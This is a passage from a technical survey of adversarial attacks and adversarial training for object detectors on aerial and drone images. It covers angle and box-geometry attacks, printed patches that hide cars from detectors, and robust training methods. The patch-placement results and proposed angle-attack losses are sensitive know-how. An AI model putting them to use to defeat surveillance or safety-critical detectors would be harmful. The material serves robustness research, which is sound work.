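No published attack on a rotated-box detector, in optical or radar images, appears to explicitly target the predicted angle. Several attacks use angles in other ways. *SAIPAS* (2025) attacks models that recognise targets in radar images, and aims to work whatever the target's angle to the radar. It fits a rotated box around the target only to place the perturbation correctly. *Just Rotate it* (2022) uses an object's rotation to trigger a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training. *DGA* (2024),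 by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, deals with the direction of an adversarial patch.

*ColorFD* tested its attack on 407 aircraft in 100 images, choosing aircraft partly because they appear in many orientations. But the attack aimed to hide the aircraft from the detector, and the paper measured success by the share hidden and by AP50.

The closest thing to an explicit angle attack comes from driving, where detectors predict three-dimensional boxes and each vehicle's direction on the road. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*, attacked such detectors with PGD in up to 50 steps, with a limit of 5 levels per pixel value. One version raised the error in the class. Another raised the sum of the errors in location, orientation and velocity:

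$$L=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\|\text{loc}_i-\text{loc}_i^*\|_1+\|\text{orie}_i-\text{orie}_i^*\|_1+\|\text{vel}_i-\text{vel}_i^*\|_1\Big).$$

The class attack usually did more damage. It reduced DETR3D's mAP from 34.7% to 8.0%, while the summed attack reduced it to 14.5%. The exceptions included both detectors that work from a single camera image. One of them, FCOS3D, fell from 32.1% to 8.6% under the class attack and to 5.2% under the summed attack. The clean scores come from a larger set of images than the attacked scores.

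These mAP figures barely reflect orientation, however, because the benchmark, nuScenes, matches predictions to objects by the distance between their centres. Turning a box in place therefore cannot lower its mAP. Unlike the matching used for AngleGap, this rule also keeps badly turned boxes in the measurement of angle error. Under AutoPGD, a stronger variant of PGD, five detectors had average orientation errors of 47 to 59 degrees. Part of that error would have occurred without an attack, and Xie and colleagues did not report a separate result for the orientation term.

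Research on detectors that use laser scans (LiDAR) gives a better reason to suspect that predicted angles are vulnerable to attack. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined the objects that detectors still found correctly under attack, and split the remaining errors into size, position and yaw, the direction an object faces. Yaw was disproportionately sensitive to the perturbations, even where the detector kept the right class. Losses in mAP did not predict these errors. Two detectors whose mAP was extremely sensitive to one of the attacks placed their remaining boxes more precisely than others did.

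The same may not hold for ships in aerial images. Laser scans record points instead of pixels. Yaw also covers the full circle, so a detector that confuses the front and back of a car makes an error of 180 degrees, while the angle error of a rotated box is at most 90 degrees.

### Deforming a horizontal box

Two methods for aerial images directly attack the geometry of horizontal boxes. The first, from Dai (2024), *An adversarial example attack method based on predicted bounding box adaptive deformation*, deforms the boxes. It starts from the location loss of the YOLOv4 detector, which penalises a wrong ratio of width to height. Raising that loss changes the ratio but, according to Dai, has limited effect on the lengths of the sides.

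The adaptive deformation method compares each side of the predicted box with the true side, then lengthens the side that is longer relative to its true length and shortens the other. A separate term based on the areas of the predicted and true boxes prevents the attack from changing only one side. The full loss adds this deformation to the usual location, class and confidence errors.

Dai added the deformation to iterative FGSM (I-FGSM) and PGD, using ten steps and changing each pixel value by at most 6 levels. The next table gives the detectors' mAP in per cent.

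| Detector and dataset | Clean | I-FGSM | I-FGSM with deformation | PGD | PGD with deformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv4, NWPU VHR-10 | 89.52 | 3.08 | 0.80 | 4.53 | 2.24 |
| YOLOv5s, NWPU VHR-10 | 90.37 | 7.14 | 6.56 | 11.78 | 10.50 |
| YOLOv4, DIOR | 71.70 | 2.53 | 2.04 | 2.55 | 1.88 |
| YOLOv5m, DIOR | 73.10 | 4.95 | 2.84 | 6.92 | 4.64 |
| YOLOv5l, DIOR | 73.93 | 4.84 | 3.18 | 5.26 | 4.09 |

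The deformation strengthens the attack in every row, but the ordinary attacks had already removed most of the accuracy. The gain also depends on careful tuning. Dai tried weights for the deformation from 0 to 9.9 in steps of 0.1 and reported the best. With one setting of the other losses, only weights between 1.7 and 3.3 improved on I-FGSM, and all others made the attack weaker. Since Dai chose the weights by their results on the attacked images, the gain would probably be smaller on new images.

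For some classes, the method raised average precision instead of lowering it. With YOLOv4 on NWPU VHR-10 under I-FGSM, it cut average precision for tennis courts from 9.10% to 0.12%, but raised it for storage tanks from 0.25% to 1.62% and for vehicles from 0.28% to 2.19%. Under PGD, the figure for vehicles rose from 0.33% to 8.79%. Dai attributes the increases to tanks and parked cars standing close together, so that a deformed box can overlap a neighboring object's true box and count as a correct detection of that object.

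The idea of enlarging whatever error is already there carries over to the angle, and the squared sine does this. It would also need to be balanced against the other losses. Accidental matches with neighbouring objects should not occur, because a box that turns about its own centre stays centred on its own object. In the row of ships, it never comes near an IoU of 0.5 with a neighbour's true box. The angle error also reaches its maximum at 90 degrees, so an attacker cannot keep increasing the damage as they can by lengthening a side.

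### Drifting a box off its object

The other method pushes boxes away from their objects. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested it on horizontal-box detectors in *Threatening Patch Attacks on Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images*, using 2,000 images each from DIOR and DOTA. The attack divides each object's box into a grid and covers one cell at a time to find which cells matter most to the detector. It then changes the pixel values in those cells by at most 10 levels. The "patches" are these altered cells, not printed patterns, and on DIOR they cover about 6% of the image.

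An older loss, from the attack RAP, pushes the coordinates of every box towards enormous values so that the boxes cover the whole image. With so few pixels to change, the attack can never reach that goal. The loss therefore keeps producing large gradients, which drown out those of the class loss. Sun and colleagues replaced it with the box-drifting loss. Write $b_i$ for the box of object $i$ on the clean image and $b'$ for any box the detector now predicts:

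$$L_{\text{drift}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{b'}\,\mathrm{IoU}(b_i,b').$$

The attack lowers this sum together with the class scores. Once no predicted box overlaps an object's original box, that object stops contributing to the gradient, and the attack can work on the others.

| Detector | Clean mAP | Class loss alone | With RAP's coordinate loss | With drifting loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 88.3% | 55.2% | 50.9% | 47.8% |
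| FCOS | 87.3% | 55.8% | 52.6% | 47.0% |
| RetinaNet | 87.3% | 42.9% | 42.6% | 39.6% |

On DIOR with a ResNet-50 backbone, adding the drifting loss to the class loss lowered mAP by another 3 to 9 points, so attacking the geometry helped when the attack could change only a few pixels. The drifting loss also slightly increased the total size of the perturbation.

Choosing the box with the highest IoU would also help an attack on the predicted angle. Among candidates with the right centre and size, that box has rotated least from the true angle, so it is the most likely to preserve the detection.

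An attack on the angle would need a different stopping rule. Turning a box about its centre never removes all the overlap, so a loss that stays active until IoU reaches zero would keep targeting ships that already count as misses. A rotation limit based on the object's shape would work better, such as 16 degrees for an aspect ratio of 5.

As with LGP's location loss, an attack that simply replaces horizontal IoU with rotated IoU would mostly shift boxes instead of turning them.

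An attacker could block this shortcut by computing the IoU between two boxes that share the true centre, width and height, one with the true angle and the other with the predicted angle. The result is the formula at the start of this section, with the error in the predicted angle in place of $d$. The angle is the only prediction it depends on. It also gives long objects more weight and has a steep slope from the first degree of error, where the squared sine is nearly flat.

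## Printed patches and the direction they face

In an aerial image, a car can point in any direction. A patch printed for its roof also has a direction, because the patterns that attackers compute look different when rotated. A patch fixed to the roof keeps the same angle to the car, but both rotate relative to the camera whenever the car turns or a drone approaches from another side.

### What the box label has to supply

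Researchers usually compute patches by pasting them into existing images, using labels to locate the cars. A horizontal box label gives a car's centre but not its direction. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide has the same 4.8 by 3.8 metre box whether it is turned 30 degrees clockwise or anticlockwise from the horizontal, so an experimenter who guesses the wrong direction pastes the patch 60 degrees out of line.

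A rotated box gives the centre $(x,y)$, the size and the angle $\theta$. A point $(u,v)$ on the patch, measured from the patch's centre, then lands in the image at

$$\begin{pmatrix}x'\\y'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\end{pmatrix}+s\,R(\theta+\varphi)\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\end{pmatrix},$$

where $s$ is the scale, $R$ a rotation and $\varphi$ the angle between patch and car. With $\varphi$ held constant, the pasted patch turns with the car, as a real one would.

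An ordinary rotated box looks the same after half a turn, so it doesn't show which end of a car is the front. If the cars in a dataset head in all directions, a patch aligned with their boxes points towards the bonnet on half of them and towards the boot on the rest. Removing this ambiguity requires a direction label that covers all 360 degrees.

### The Direction-Guided Attack

In aerial images, a patch's orientation relative to the camera often varies. Zhou and colleagues find that existing methods assume it is fixed, and they argue that patches computed under this assumption become less effective in real scenes. They designed their Direction-Guided Attack to address this problem.

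Du, Chen and colleagues made this assumption when designing the best-known printed patches for aerial images, described in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021). They rotated each pasted patch by at most 20 degrees in either direction to allow for careless placement. If a drone can approach from any direction, a patch fixed to a roof appears within that range in only one view out of nine.

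The Direction-Guided Attack controls the patch's orientation relative to the vehicle with affine transformations, which shift, turn, scale or shear an image. The formula above is a simple case of such a transformation. The attack's three losses lower the detector's confidence, keep the colours printable and smooth the pattern. None of the losses involves the angle of the predicted box, so "direction-guided" refers only to how the patch lies on the vehicle.

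To test patches this way, Zhou and colleagues made a dataset, SJTU-4K. They flew a small drone over 20 streets and car parks on their campus, at nine heights from 20 to 120 metres, and varied the camera's tilt and direction. They cut the photographs into 1,024 by 1,024 pixel squares, which gave 10,260 training images with 57,172 cars and 6,345 test images with 19,969 cars. Each car has a rotated box with an angle over the full 360 degrees, which distinguishes the car's front from its back.

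They also ran physical experiments, with scaled-down scenes and at full size, and report that the attack stays robust when the camera's direction is unknown. Isolating the effect of direction would require testing the same patch at several angles to the same car and varying the camera's heading separately. A patch that works at only one angle to the car could still be dangerous, since whoever attaches it chooses that angle, but one that works from only one camera direction is much less of a threat.

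### EVD4UAV and the effect of height

*EVD4UAV* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2024) provides rotated-box labels, but the three detectors it attacks (Faster R-CNN, the transformer DETR and YOLOv8) all predict horizontal boxes in their standard form. The attack losses act only on scores and classes. The dataset labels 90,886 vehicles in 6,284 drone images with horizontal boxes, rotated boxes and exact outlines. The drone flew at 50, 70 and 90 metres over roads, car parks and residential areas in California and Ohio, with its camera pointing almost straight down.

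Sun, Guo and colleagues pasted the patches digitally, one at the centre of each vehicle, and do not describe rotating them to match the vehicle's heading. The dataset could therefore support a test of patch direction, but the published experiments are about height. The table gives mAP50 in per cent.

| Detector | Patch | 50 m | 70 m | 90 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | none | 95.0 | 94.7 | 95.7 |
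| Faster R-CNN | random noise | 93.0 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | computed on Faster R-CNN | 17.5 | 29.0 | 51.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | computed on YOLOv8 | 51.1 | 68.5 | 92.4 |
| DETR | none | 95.2 | 93.1 | 91.5 |
| DETR | random noise | 93.8 | 91.7 | 90.1 |
| DETR | computed on DETR | 50.7 | 73.9 | 87.5 |
| DETR | computed on YOLOv8 | 31.3 | 53.9 | 86.2 |
| YOLOv8 | none | 98.2 | 98.9 | 99.1 |
| YOLOv8 | random noise | 95.3 | 95.8 | 98.0 |
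| YOLOv8 | computed on YOLOv8 | 33.7 | 10.0 | 74.5 |

Patches of random noise hardly affect the detectors, so the damage comes from the computed pattern and not from covering part of the vehicle. Most of that damage is gone at 90 metres. The patch shrinks from 50 pixels across at the lowest height to 40 and then 30. If the camera's zoom stayed the same, the vehicles should shrink slightly more than that, so the patch would cover at least as much of each vehicle at 90 metres as at 50 metres. It probably fails because too few pixels are left to carry the pattern.

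How much of each vehicle the patch covers also matters. A patch 30 pixels across leaves YOLOv8 at 84.2% from 50 metres, where it covers little of each vehicle, and at 39.9% from 70 metres, where it covers more. At 90 metres the figure rises to 74.5%, so neither pixel count nor coverage alone explains the results.

DETR fails the transfer check described earlier. Patches computed on YOLOv8 harm it more at every height than patches computed on DETR itself, by about 20 points at 50 and 70 metres, so its white-box scores overstate its robustness. Patches transfer weakly to YOLOv8, which keeps an average of 92.4% under those from DETR and 95.8% under those from Faster R-CNN.

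Two other attacks used no detector. One used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to make vehicles match the word "vehicle" less and "boat" more. YOLOv8 averaged 91.4% under this attack. The other pushed the features of patched vehicles away from those of unpatched ones and harmed YOLOv8 no more than random noise did.

### From the screen to the roof

Printing, weather and the camera can all change how a physical patch looks in an image, but they don't affect a patch that is pasted in digitally. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) studied how much of a patch's digital effect remains under these physical conditions. Their detector, YOLOv3, predicts horizontal boxes and was trained on overhead images of cars. They compared a patch on the car's roof with strips on the ground around three sides of the car and strips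 along only two sides.

Their main digital measure is the average drop in the objectness score, YOLOv3's confidence that a box contains any object. They also report mAP, which was 56.2% without patches.

| Placement | Fall in objectness | mAP, computed pattern | mAP, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 72.6% | 6.0% | 20.0% |
| Strips on three sides | 85.5% | 7.5% | 27.3% |
| Strips on two sides | 67.4% | 10.9% | 39.7% |

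The strips on three sides of the vehicle do best by objectness, but the roof patch is slightly ahead by mAP, so the finding that off-vehicle patches work better in digital tests depends on the measure. Simulating weather while computing a patch helps the attack in all six comparisons by mAP but in none by objectness, so the study's conclusion that it does not help also depends on the measure.

In Woo and Lee's tests, a random pattern on the roof patch removes 36 of the 50 points of mAP that the computed one removes, and on the strips on three sides it removes 29 of 49. The computed pattern accounts for most of the drop only with the strips on two sides. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the computed patterns rather than to occlusion, but these figures suggest otherwise for the roof patch. Their detector was far less accurate to begin with than those tested on EVD4UAV, which may be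 why random patterns affected it so much more.

The physical measurements in the 2026 study come from Du and colleagues, who had used the same type of detector and the same roof and three-sided designs. They put printed patches on or around three cars and filmed them from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres over a car park. To measure the physical effect, they divided a car's average objectness with the patch by its average without it. The next table gives that ratio as a percentage fall for parked cars in sunlight, beside the digital result from the same study.

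| Patch and site | Digital fall | Printed, grey car | Printed, white car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof, side street | 71% | 75% | 72% |
| Strips on three sides, side street | 81% | 57% | 25% |
| Roof, car park | 88% | 49% | 25% |

The digital and physical measures average the scores slightly differently, but the pattern is clear enough. On the side street, the roof patch lost none of its effect when printed, while the strips lost much of theirs on one car and most of it on the other. Over the car park, the printed roof patch did as badly on the white car as the strips did on the street, although it had looked the strongest of all in the digital tests. The score for a third car there, blue and parked in shade, fell by 79%.

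Woo and Lee's explanation is that a roof patch moves with the car and stays visible, whereas strips on the ground depend on exact alignment with it. This fits the side street but does not explain the car park, where the roof patch also moved with the car. The greater height may have mattered, as it did on EVD4UAV, but the site, the camera and the patch itself also changed. Three cars are too few to separate these effects, and nobody varied the angle between patch and car.

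The effect of a given percentage fall depends on the starting score. A car that scores 0.9 without a patch would score about 0.23 after a 75% fall, well below the detection threshold of 0.5 that Du and colleagues used. After a 25% fall, it would score about 0.67, and the detector would still report it.

Other studies report more success with patches that leave the object uncovered. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) reports drops in average precision of up to 87.86% in white-box attacks and 85.48% in black-box ones, and describes patches that work from outside the target. Its physical tests used scaled-down scenes. *CBA* (2023) argues that patches covering the object affect aerial detectors only slightly and transfer poorly, while background patterns work in physical tests without touching the object. This conflicts with the side-street results, and a fair comparison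 would need the same cars, detector and patch area.

*Digital-to-Physical Visual Consistency Optimization for Adversarial Patch Generation in Remote Sensing Scenes* (2024) focuses on the visual mismatch between a pasted patch and its surroundings. Its tests use simulated 3D scenes, which make lighting and other conditions easy to control but omit the effects of printing and of a real camera.

All the full-size tests with known camera heights were done from 120 metres or lower. The roof patch of Du and colleagues was about 1.2 metres long, and in a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels it would be four pixels long and three wide. Hardly any of its pattern would survive, so these tests are better evidence about images taken from drones and tall buildings than about satellite images.

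### Whether a patch turns the predicted box

No published study appears to have tested whether a printed patch changes the angle of a rotated box. The patches of Du and colleagues and of Woo and Lee lower the highest objectness score in the image, and the detector they attack doesn't predict angles. Sun and colleagues attack box geometry with their box-drifting loss, but they used horizontal boxes and printed nothing.

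Suppression is therefore the only effect with direct evidence, but the usual metrics would probably not reveal whether a patch had rotated the predicted box. An otherwise correct box around a car can be rotated by about 35 degrees before mAP50 counts it as a miss, and objectness does not measure angle at all.

A roof patch trained only to lower a rotated-box detector's confidence may also change the predicted angle, because the patch alters the features used to estimate the angle and the loss does not constrain that estimate. The effect might be small, because the car's outline remains visible around the patch, or irrelevant, because the detector discards the box anyway.

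Du and colleagues already paired boxes from before and after an attack, which measuring the change in angle would also require. They lowered the detection threshold almost to zero and paired each car's original box with the highest-scoring box that still overlapped it enough. This let them read a car's score even when the detector no longer reported the car. Applying the same pairing to a rotated-box detector on SJTU-4K, with a loose enough overlap requirement, would give the change in angle for suppressed cars as well as for those still detected.

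## Adversarial training when the loss has an angle term

Adversarial training of a rotated-box detector uses the same min-max formula as for a classifier, but the loss inside it is a sum over class, position, size and angle:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(I,T)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big(L_{\text{cls}}+L_{\text{pos}}+L_{\text{size}}+\lambda L_{\theta}\big)(\phi,\,I+\delta,\,T)\Big].$$

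Here $\lambda$ is the weight of the angle term, and a single perturbation $\delta$ has to raise all four terms for every object in the image. Gaussian losses combine position, size and angle in one number, which reduces the sum to two terms.

Researchers developed the main methods for adversarially training object detectors on ground-level photographs with horizontal boxes, mostly from PASCAL VOC and MS COCO. These boxes have a position, a width and a height but no angle, so any claim about how the methods affect angle prediction is an inference.

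### How much the total loss protects the angle

No term in the sum is negative, so a small total loss under every allowed perturbation also means a small angle loss. But this limit on the angle error can be very weak. With smooth L1 and $\lambda=1$, a total loss of 1 for one object allows an angle error of 86 degrees.

A ship with an aspect ratio of 5 counts as a miss when its predicted box is turned by nearly 16 degrees. To rule out that error with smooth L1, the ship's total loss would have to stay below 0.04. With the KL loss, staying below 0.84 is enough if the box is otherwise exact. A robust total loss is therefore more informative about a ship's angle when the detector uses the KL loss.

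### One training step and its cost

A training step has four parts:

1. Take a batch of images and add random noise within the budget.
2. Hold the weights still and take $K$ steps on the images, as in PGD, to raise a chosen attack loss.
3. Decide whether to train on the perturbed images alone or to mix in clean ones, for example with the loss $\rho\,L(I+\delta)+(1-\rho)\,L(I)$.
4. Hold the perturbation still, compute the gradient with respect to the weights, and update them.

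The attack loss in part 2 can be the whole sum or any subset of its terms, and need not match the loss in part 4. If the attacker computes $S$ separate perturbations from different losses and keeps one, the training step takes $KS+1$ backward passes and about as many forward passes.

| Training | Perturbations $S$ | Steps $K$ | Backward passes per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 1 |
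| One-step attacks on class and location | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| One-step attacks on class, location and angle | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Ten-step PGD on the total loss | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Ten-step PGD on class, location and angle | 3 | 10 | 31 |

Mixing in a clean copy of the batch adds one more pass. Each pass also takes a lot of computation on aerial images. A 1,024 × 1,024 image has nearly 12 times as many pixels as the 300 × 300 images used in many experiments on ground-level photographs.

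FreeAT avoids most of the extra computation. It uses the same backward pass to get gradients for the image and the weights, then updates the perturbation and the weights together. It repeats this $m$ times on each batch and divides the number of epochs by $m$. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, compared it with ten-step PGD training on Faster R-CNN. With $m=4$, FreeAT reached an mAP50 of 32.2% under an attack on the class loss, against 32.4% for PGD training, which took about ten times as long. Lowering $m$ to 2 raised clean accuracy from 69.7% to 75.7% but reduced accuracy under attack to 25.7%.

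FreeAT saves less when the attack and the weight update use different losses, because each loss then needs its own backward pass.

### MTD: keeping the more harmful perturbation

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, compared the image gradients of the class and location losses. The gradients had different sizes and often pointed in different directions, so an attack on the summed loss could be a poor compromise between the two. But the two tasks share most of the network, and an attack on either one also harmed the other.

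The MTD method computes one perturbation from the class loss and another from the location loss. Both start from the same random point and take one full-size FGSM step. For each image separately, MTD then measures the total loss on the two perturbed versions and trains on the version with the higher loss.

Zhang and Wang tested MTD on SSD, a single-stage detector, using PASCAL VOC and a perturbation budget of 8 levels. The table gives mAP50 in per cent.

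| Trained against | Clean | Class attack | Location attack | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Class attack | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 |
| Location attack | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 |
| Attack on the total loss | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| MTD | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 |

Training against location attacks gave less protection from location attacks than training against class attacks did. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (Chen, Kung and Chen, 2021) reports the same order under a ten-step attack, with 27.9% for location training and 33.4% for class training. If the angle behaves like location, training on angle attacks alone may not be the best defence against them.

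### Extending MTD to the angle

The natural extension adds a third perturbation, computed from the angle alone:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(I,T)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\{\delta_{\text{cls}},\,\delta_{\text{loc}},\,\delta_{\theta}\}} L(\phi,\,I+\delta,\,T)\Big],\qquad \delta_\theta=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\sum_i\sin^2(\theta_i-\theta_i^*).$$

This extension is derived here, not taken from an experiment. The angle needs its own perturbation because an attack on the whole box can often raise the loss more easily by moving the box than by turning it.

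MTD's selection rule would choose the class perturbation on most images, so the detector would rarely train on a turned box. Without the boundary discontinuity, the smooth L1 angle loss can't exceed 1.07, even for a box turned by 90 degrees. The class loss has no upper limit, and reaches 4.6 when the probability of the true class falls to 1%.

A simple fix is to use each of the three losses in turn, one per batch. This also reduces the number of backward passes from $3K+1$ to $K+1$, but training no longer searches for the worst of the three. Another option is to divide each loss by its typical value under attack before comparing them. The selection then depends on those typical values, which change as the detector becomes more robust.

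Li, Chen and Hu write MTD differently, taking the larger of the class and box losses for each object and adding up the results. With an angle loss, this becomes

$$\sum_i\max\{L_{\text{cls},i},\;L_{\text{loc},i},\;L_{\theta,i}\}.$$

One perturbation could then attack both a ship's angle and a storage tank's class in the same image, using a single gradient per step. The three losses would still need comparable scales.

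### Balancing objects and classes

A few objects or one common class can dominate an attack on the summed loss. Chen and colleagues therefore limit each object's class and box losses to a maximum $\beta$, average them within each class, and then average over the $C$ classes in the image:

$$L_{\text{attack}}=\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac1{n_c}\sum_{j=1}^{n_c}\big[\min(L_{\text{cls},j},\beta)+\min(L_{\text{loc},j},\beta)\big].$$

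The inner sum runs over the $n_c$ starting boxes matched to objects of class $c$. Only the perturbation uses this loss, and the weight update uses the ordinary one.

Class-wise averaging could matter more in aerial images than in ground-level photographs. If a harbour scene has 60 small vehicles and two ships, with one matched box per object, the ships get 3% of the weight in an ordinary average and half in a class-wise average. On ground-level photographs the benefit was small. Under a ten-step class attack on MS COCO, class-wise training reached 14.2%, compared with 13.0% for a fast version of MTD. On PASCAL VOC, where most images contain few classes, the figures were 22.4% and 22.1%.

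The limit $\beta$ had a larger effect. Without class averaging, setting $\beta$ to 6 raised mAP50 under the class attack from 17.3% to 21.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 46.9% to 43.0%.

For a rotated box, the right limit depends on the loss. A limit of 6 never affects a smooth L1 angle term that stays below 1.07. For a ship with an aspect ratio of 5, the raw KL loss reaches 6 at an angle error of 46 degrees, well past the error at which the box counts as a miss. A limit of about 0.85 on the KL loss would be better for long objects, because the loss is between 0.76 and 0.89 when angle error alone lowers the IoU to 0.5, for every aspect ratio of 3 or more. The attack would then stop targeting each ship at about the point where the detector misses it, and use the rest of its budget on other objects.

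### RobustDet and the stronger tests

Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, investigated why adversarial training reduces detectors' accuracy on clean images so much. When they trained an already robust detector a little further on clean images, its loss rose on most perturbed images. Training on perturbed images raised the loss on clean images even more. In the first few layers, clean and perturbed images sometimes produced opposite gradients.

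The detector RobustDet therefore uses different filters for different images. A small network, the discriminator, takes the image as input and outputs $M$ weights $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_M$. Each convolution then uses a blend of $M$ learned filters, $\sum_i\pi_i\,\phi_i$. Training pushes apart the discriminator's outputs for clean and perturbed images. A second version of the detector also learns to reconstruct the clean image from the features of the perturbed one.

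On PASCAL VOC, the first version had 75.4% accuracy on clean images and 41.5% under a class attack, compared with 48.0% and 29.1% for MTD.

Li, Chen and Hu then attacked RobustDet's released model with the same budget of 8 levels but a smaller PGD step. Earlier tests had used a step equal to the whole budget. With a step that large, an attack that starts from the clean image can only lower a pixel value by 8 levels, raise it by 8 or leave it unchanged. A step of 2 levels also reaches values in between. The table gives their mAP50 results for SSD on PASCAL VOC, in per cent.

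| Training | Clean | Class attack | Location attack | Class-wise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| RobustDet | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Total loss | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 20.3 |
| MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 | 19.6 |
| Class-wise | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 20.4 |

RobustDet did worse than a detector with no defence. Its discriminator recognised only large perturbations, and several small steps got past it.

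The table also shows that training with the more elaborate attack losses (MTD and class-wise) was no better than training against the plain total loss, although Zhang and Wang had found MTD about 11 points better under the class attack. Adding a third perturbation based on the angle term may therefore improve mAP50 very little. It could still make angle predictions more robust, which mAP50 hardly measures.

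### Robust backbones

Most detectors start from a backbone pretrained to classify images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Earlier work on robust detectors used ordinary backbones and began adversarial training only on the detection data. Li, Chen and Hu started from a backbone adversarially trained on ImageNet. They then trained the whole detector with FreeAT, using a tenth of the usual learning rate for the backbone to preserve what it had learned.

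With Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, the full recipe raised clean accuracy from 58.5% to 69.7% and accuracy under the class attack from 19.0% to 32.2%. The backbone accounts for most of the gain under attack. Changing only its starting weights, with the same optimiser and learning rate, gave 64.7% clean accuracy and 29.0% under the class attack. A frozen robust backbone gave 30.0% under the class attack. Training an ordinary backbone for ten times as long did not bring it level with the robust one.

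The rest of the detector mattered less than the backbone. On MS COCO, with a budget of 4 levels, Li, Chen and Hu applied the recipe to a two-stage detector, a single-stage detector and a transformer. Under the class attack, the detectors' mAP50 was 25.5%, 25.2% and 27.7% with a ResNet-50 backbone, and 32.4%, 31.7% and 32.0% with ConvNeXt-T, a newer backbone of similar size.

Many rotated-box detectors also use ResNet-50, so publicly available robust weights should fit them without design changes. ReDet is an exception because its backbone has different filters. Adversarial training on ImageNet takes three or four times as much compute as ordinary training, but downloading the weights makes it unnecessary to repeat that training.

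This recipe may help less on aerial images, for two reasons. First, attacks caused the largest relative drop in accuracy on small objects. For Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, average precision over a range of IoU thresholds fell from 15.0% to 5.6% on small objects and from 40.7% to 22.2% on large ones. Second, ImageNet training favors features that identify an object whichever way it faces, and making those features robust may do little for the features that reveal its angle.

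### Raw or periodic angle differences

An attack that maximizes the raw angle difference can turn a predicted box near the angle boundary towards the correct orientation, so the detector trains on an image made easier. Using $\sin^2\Delta$ as the attack loss avoids this.

The weight update needs a periodic loss too. Perturbations increase angle errors, which puts more boxes on the wrong side of the boundary. If objects point in all directions equally often, raising the error from 2 to 10 degrees raises the share of these boxes from one in 90 to one in 18. With a raw loss, the update pushes each of their angles the long way round. The general regression loss that Yang, Yang and colleagues describe can include a periodic function of the angle offset, so an existing detector may need only a small change.

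Gaussian losses avoid the discontinuity at the angle boundary without a separate function. *Rethinking Rotated Object Detection with Gaussian Wasserstein Distance Loss* (2021) requires the loss to be smooth at that boundary, to be consistent with IoU, and to have a usable gradient. All three properties are also useful in an attack loss.

### Square objects

*GauCho* (2025) points out that a square box's orientation can't be recovered from its Gaussian. If the attack and the weight update both use the KL loss, the attack has no gradient for turning a square box, and the update has none for correcting a box that has turned. An evaluation with the same loss would also miss this weakness. But YOLO26's $\sin^2(2\Delta)$ term would still give an attacker a gradient.

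*Structure Tensor Representation for Robust Oriented Object Detection* (2024) uses a related encoding, which stores a box's shape and direction in a small matrix. The paper describes how the network learns to predict random orientations for nearly square objects, because the loss for them is low at any angle. It proposes slightly stretching the encoded shape of a square and reducing its angle to a 90-degree range, so that a wrong angle raises the loss.

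Whether this is worth fixing depends on the use. A wrong angle on a round storage tank does no harm, but for aircraft the angle may be the reason for using a rotated-box detector.

### Conflict between class and angle gradients

If the class loss has a gradient of 5 at a pixel and the angle loss has a gradient of −1, a PGD step on the total loss raises the class loss and lowers the angle loss. When the class gradient is much larger than the angle gradient across the image, any change the attack makes to the predicted box angles is incidental.

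*Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) found that training on attacks against the total loss worked about as well as, or worse than, training on attacks against the class loss alone. Like MTD, its method computes separate class and location perturbations and keeps one. The stronger tests found no such advantage for MTD, so it is uncertain how much the conflict matters in practice, even for horizontal boxes.

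Anyone with a trained rotated-box detector could measure the conflict before choosing a recipe. Dong and colleagues compare two gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ with

$$R=\frac{g_1^{\top}g_2}{\|g_2\|^2},$$

which is negative when they oppose each other and close to zero when they are nearly independent. They used it for clean and perturbed images, but it works equally well for the class and angle losses on one image. If $R$ were clearly positive, class attacks would already turn boxes, and a separate angle perturbation would be less useful.

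### Matches that change as boxes turn

Detectors usually compute box losses only for candidates matched to a ground-truth object. SSD matches fixed default boxes to the ground-truth boxes, so a perturbation can't change the matches. The second stage of Oriented R-CNN starts from predicted proposals, which a perturbation can rotate, and this can change which proposals are matched.

Suppose a proposal needs a rotated IoU of 0.5 to match a ship with an aspect ratio of 5. Once the attack has turned the proposal by 16 degrees, it no longer matches, so its angle loss disappears and its target class changes from "ship" to "background". The total loss may fall just as the attack succeeds, and MTD's selection rule could then reject the more harmful image. The weight update would train the detector to classify the turned proposal as background instead of correcting its angle.

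One remedy is to record the matches between proposals and objects on the clean image and keep them while computing the perturbation and updating the weights. This works best while the proposals stay near their objects. If a proposal drifts onto open water, a fixed match trains the detector to predict a ship from a region that no longer contains one.

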